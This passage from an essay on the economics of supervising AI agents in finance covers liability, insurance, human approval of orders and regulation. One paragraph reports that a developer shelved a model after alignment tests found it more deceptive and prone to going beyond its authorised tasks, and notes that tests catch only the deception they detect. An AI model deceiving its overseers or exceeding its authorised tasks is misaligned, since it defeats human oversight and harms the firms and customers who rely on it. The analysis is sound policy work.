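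Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, considers supervised agents with limited powers the most plausible arrangement in finance in the near term. This fits the survey, which found mostly back-office work. But Breeden doubts that people can approve everything agents do, which suggests that supervision will have to become more selective as agents do more.

Courts can also hold a company responsible for its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information that its website chatbot gave about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, and the case involved bad advice rather than an agent acting by itself.

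Responsibility for more autonomous systems is less settled. In the Cambridge survey, regulators most often said that the financial firm should be primarily responsible for harm from AI, but only 18% of firms agreed. This uncertainty weakens deterrence. If the firm in the example thought it had only a 50% chance of having to pay, its expected loss would fall from $1 million to $500,000.

Customers may also leave a firm they don't trust. If removing approval drove away customers who brought in $5 million of profit a year, the firm would gain nothing. But until something goes wrong, customers often can't tell whether anyone is checking the agents.

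The clearest cases of restraint come from the companies that develop the models. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A developer facing strong competition therefore rejected the kind of agent that Hendrycks expects competition to favour. One reason may be that a deceptive agent is a bad product. However, OpenAI could screen out only the deception its tests detected, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

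Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay may do little to slow AI progress overall. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

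Both decisions show that a leading company can wait for weeks. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could wait for a year while its rivals continued. We also can't infer from them how the many businesses that use these models will behave, because those businesses are smaller and few would lose as much from a scandal as OpenAI or Anthropic would.

### What would make caution pay

The trading firm would keep requiring staff to approve orders if it had to bear the full cost of an accident. Making it legally liable for $1 billion isn't enough, because it has only $100 million. It would need more capital, or compulsory insurance for the other $900 million. If the firm removed approval, a fair premium for that insurance would be $9 million a year, more than the $5 million it would gain. An insurer would also have reason to check that staff really were approving orders.

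Insurance works less well if many firms use the same model, because one flaw could cause accidents at all of them at once. An insurer might then charge far more or refuse to cover them. If insurance were compulsory, a refusal would at least stop the firms from running unsupervised agents.

Cheaper supervision would help even if the law stayed the same. Suppose having people check only the riskiest orders cost $800,000 a year and prevented 90% of accidents. The firm's expected loss would fall by $900,000, so it would pay for the checks even though it could lose only $100 million in an accident. Society's expected loss would fall by $9 million.

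A law requiring all competitors to keep approval steps for their agents would protect careful firms from being undercut. Customers would pay about $5 million more a year per firm, and society would avoid an expected $10 million of accidents. Seers reports that the Bank of England signalled in June that AI might need its own rules in finance, after insisting for years that existing ones were enough. Such rules would work best for business that firms can't easily move abroad, because otherwise the least careful country could set the standard for everyone.
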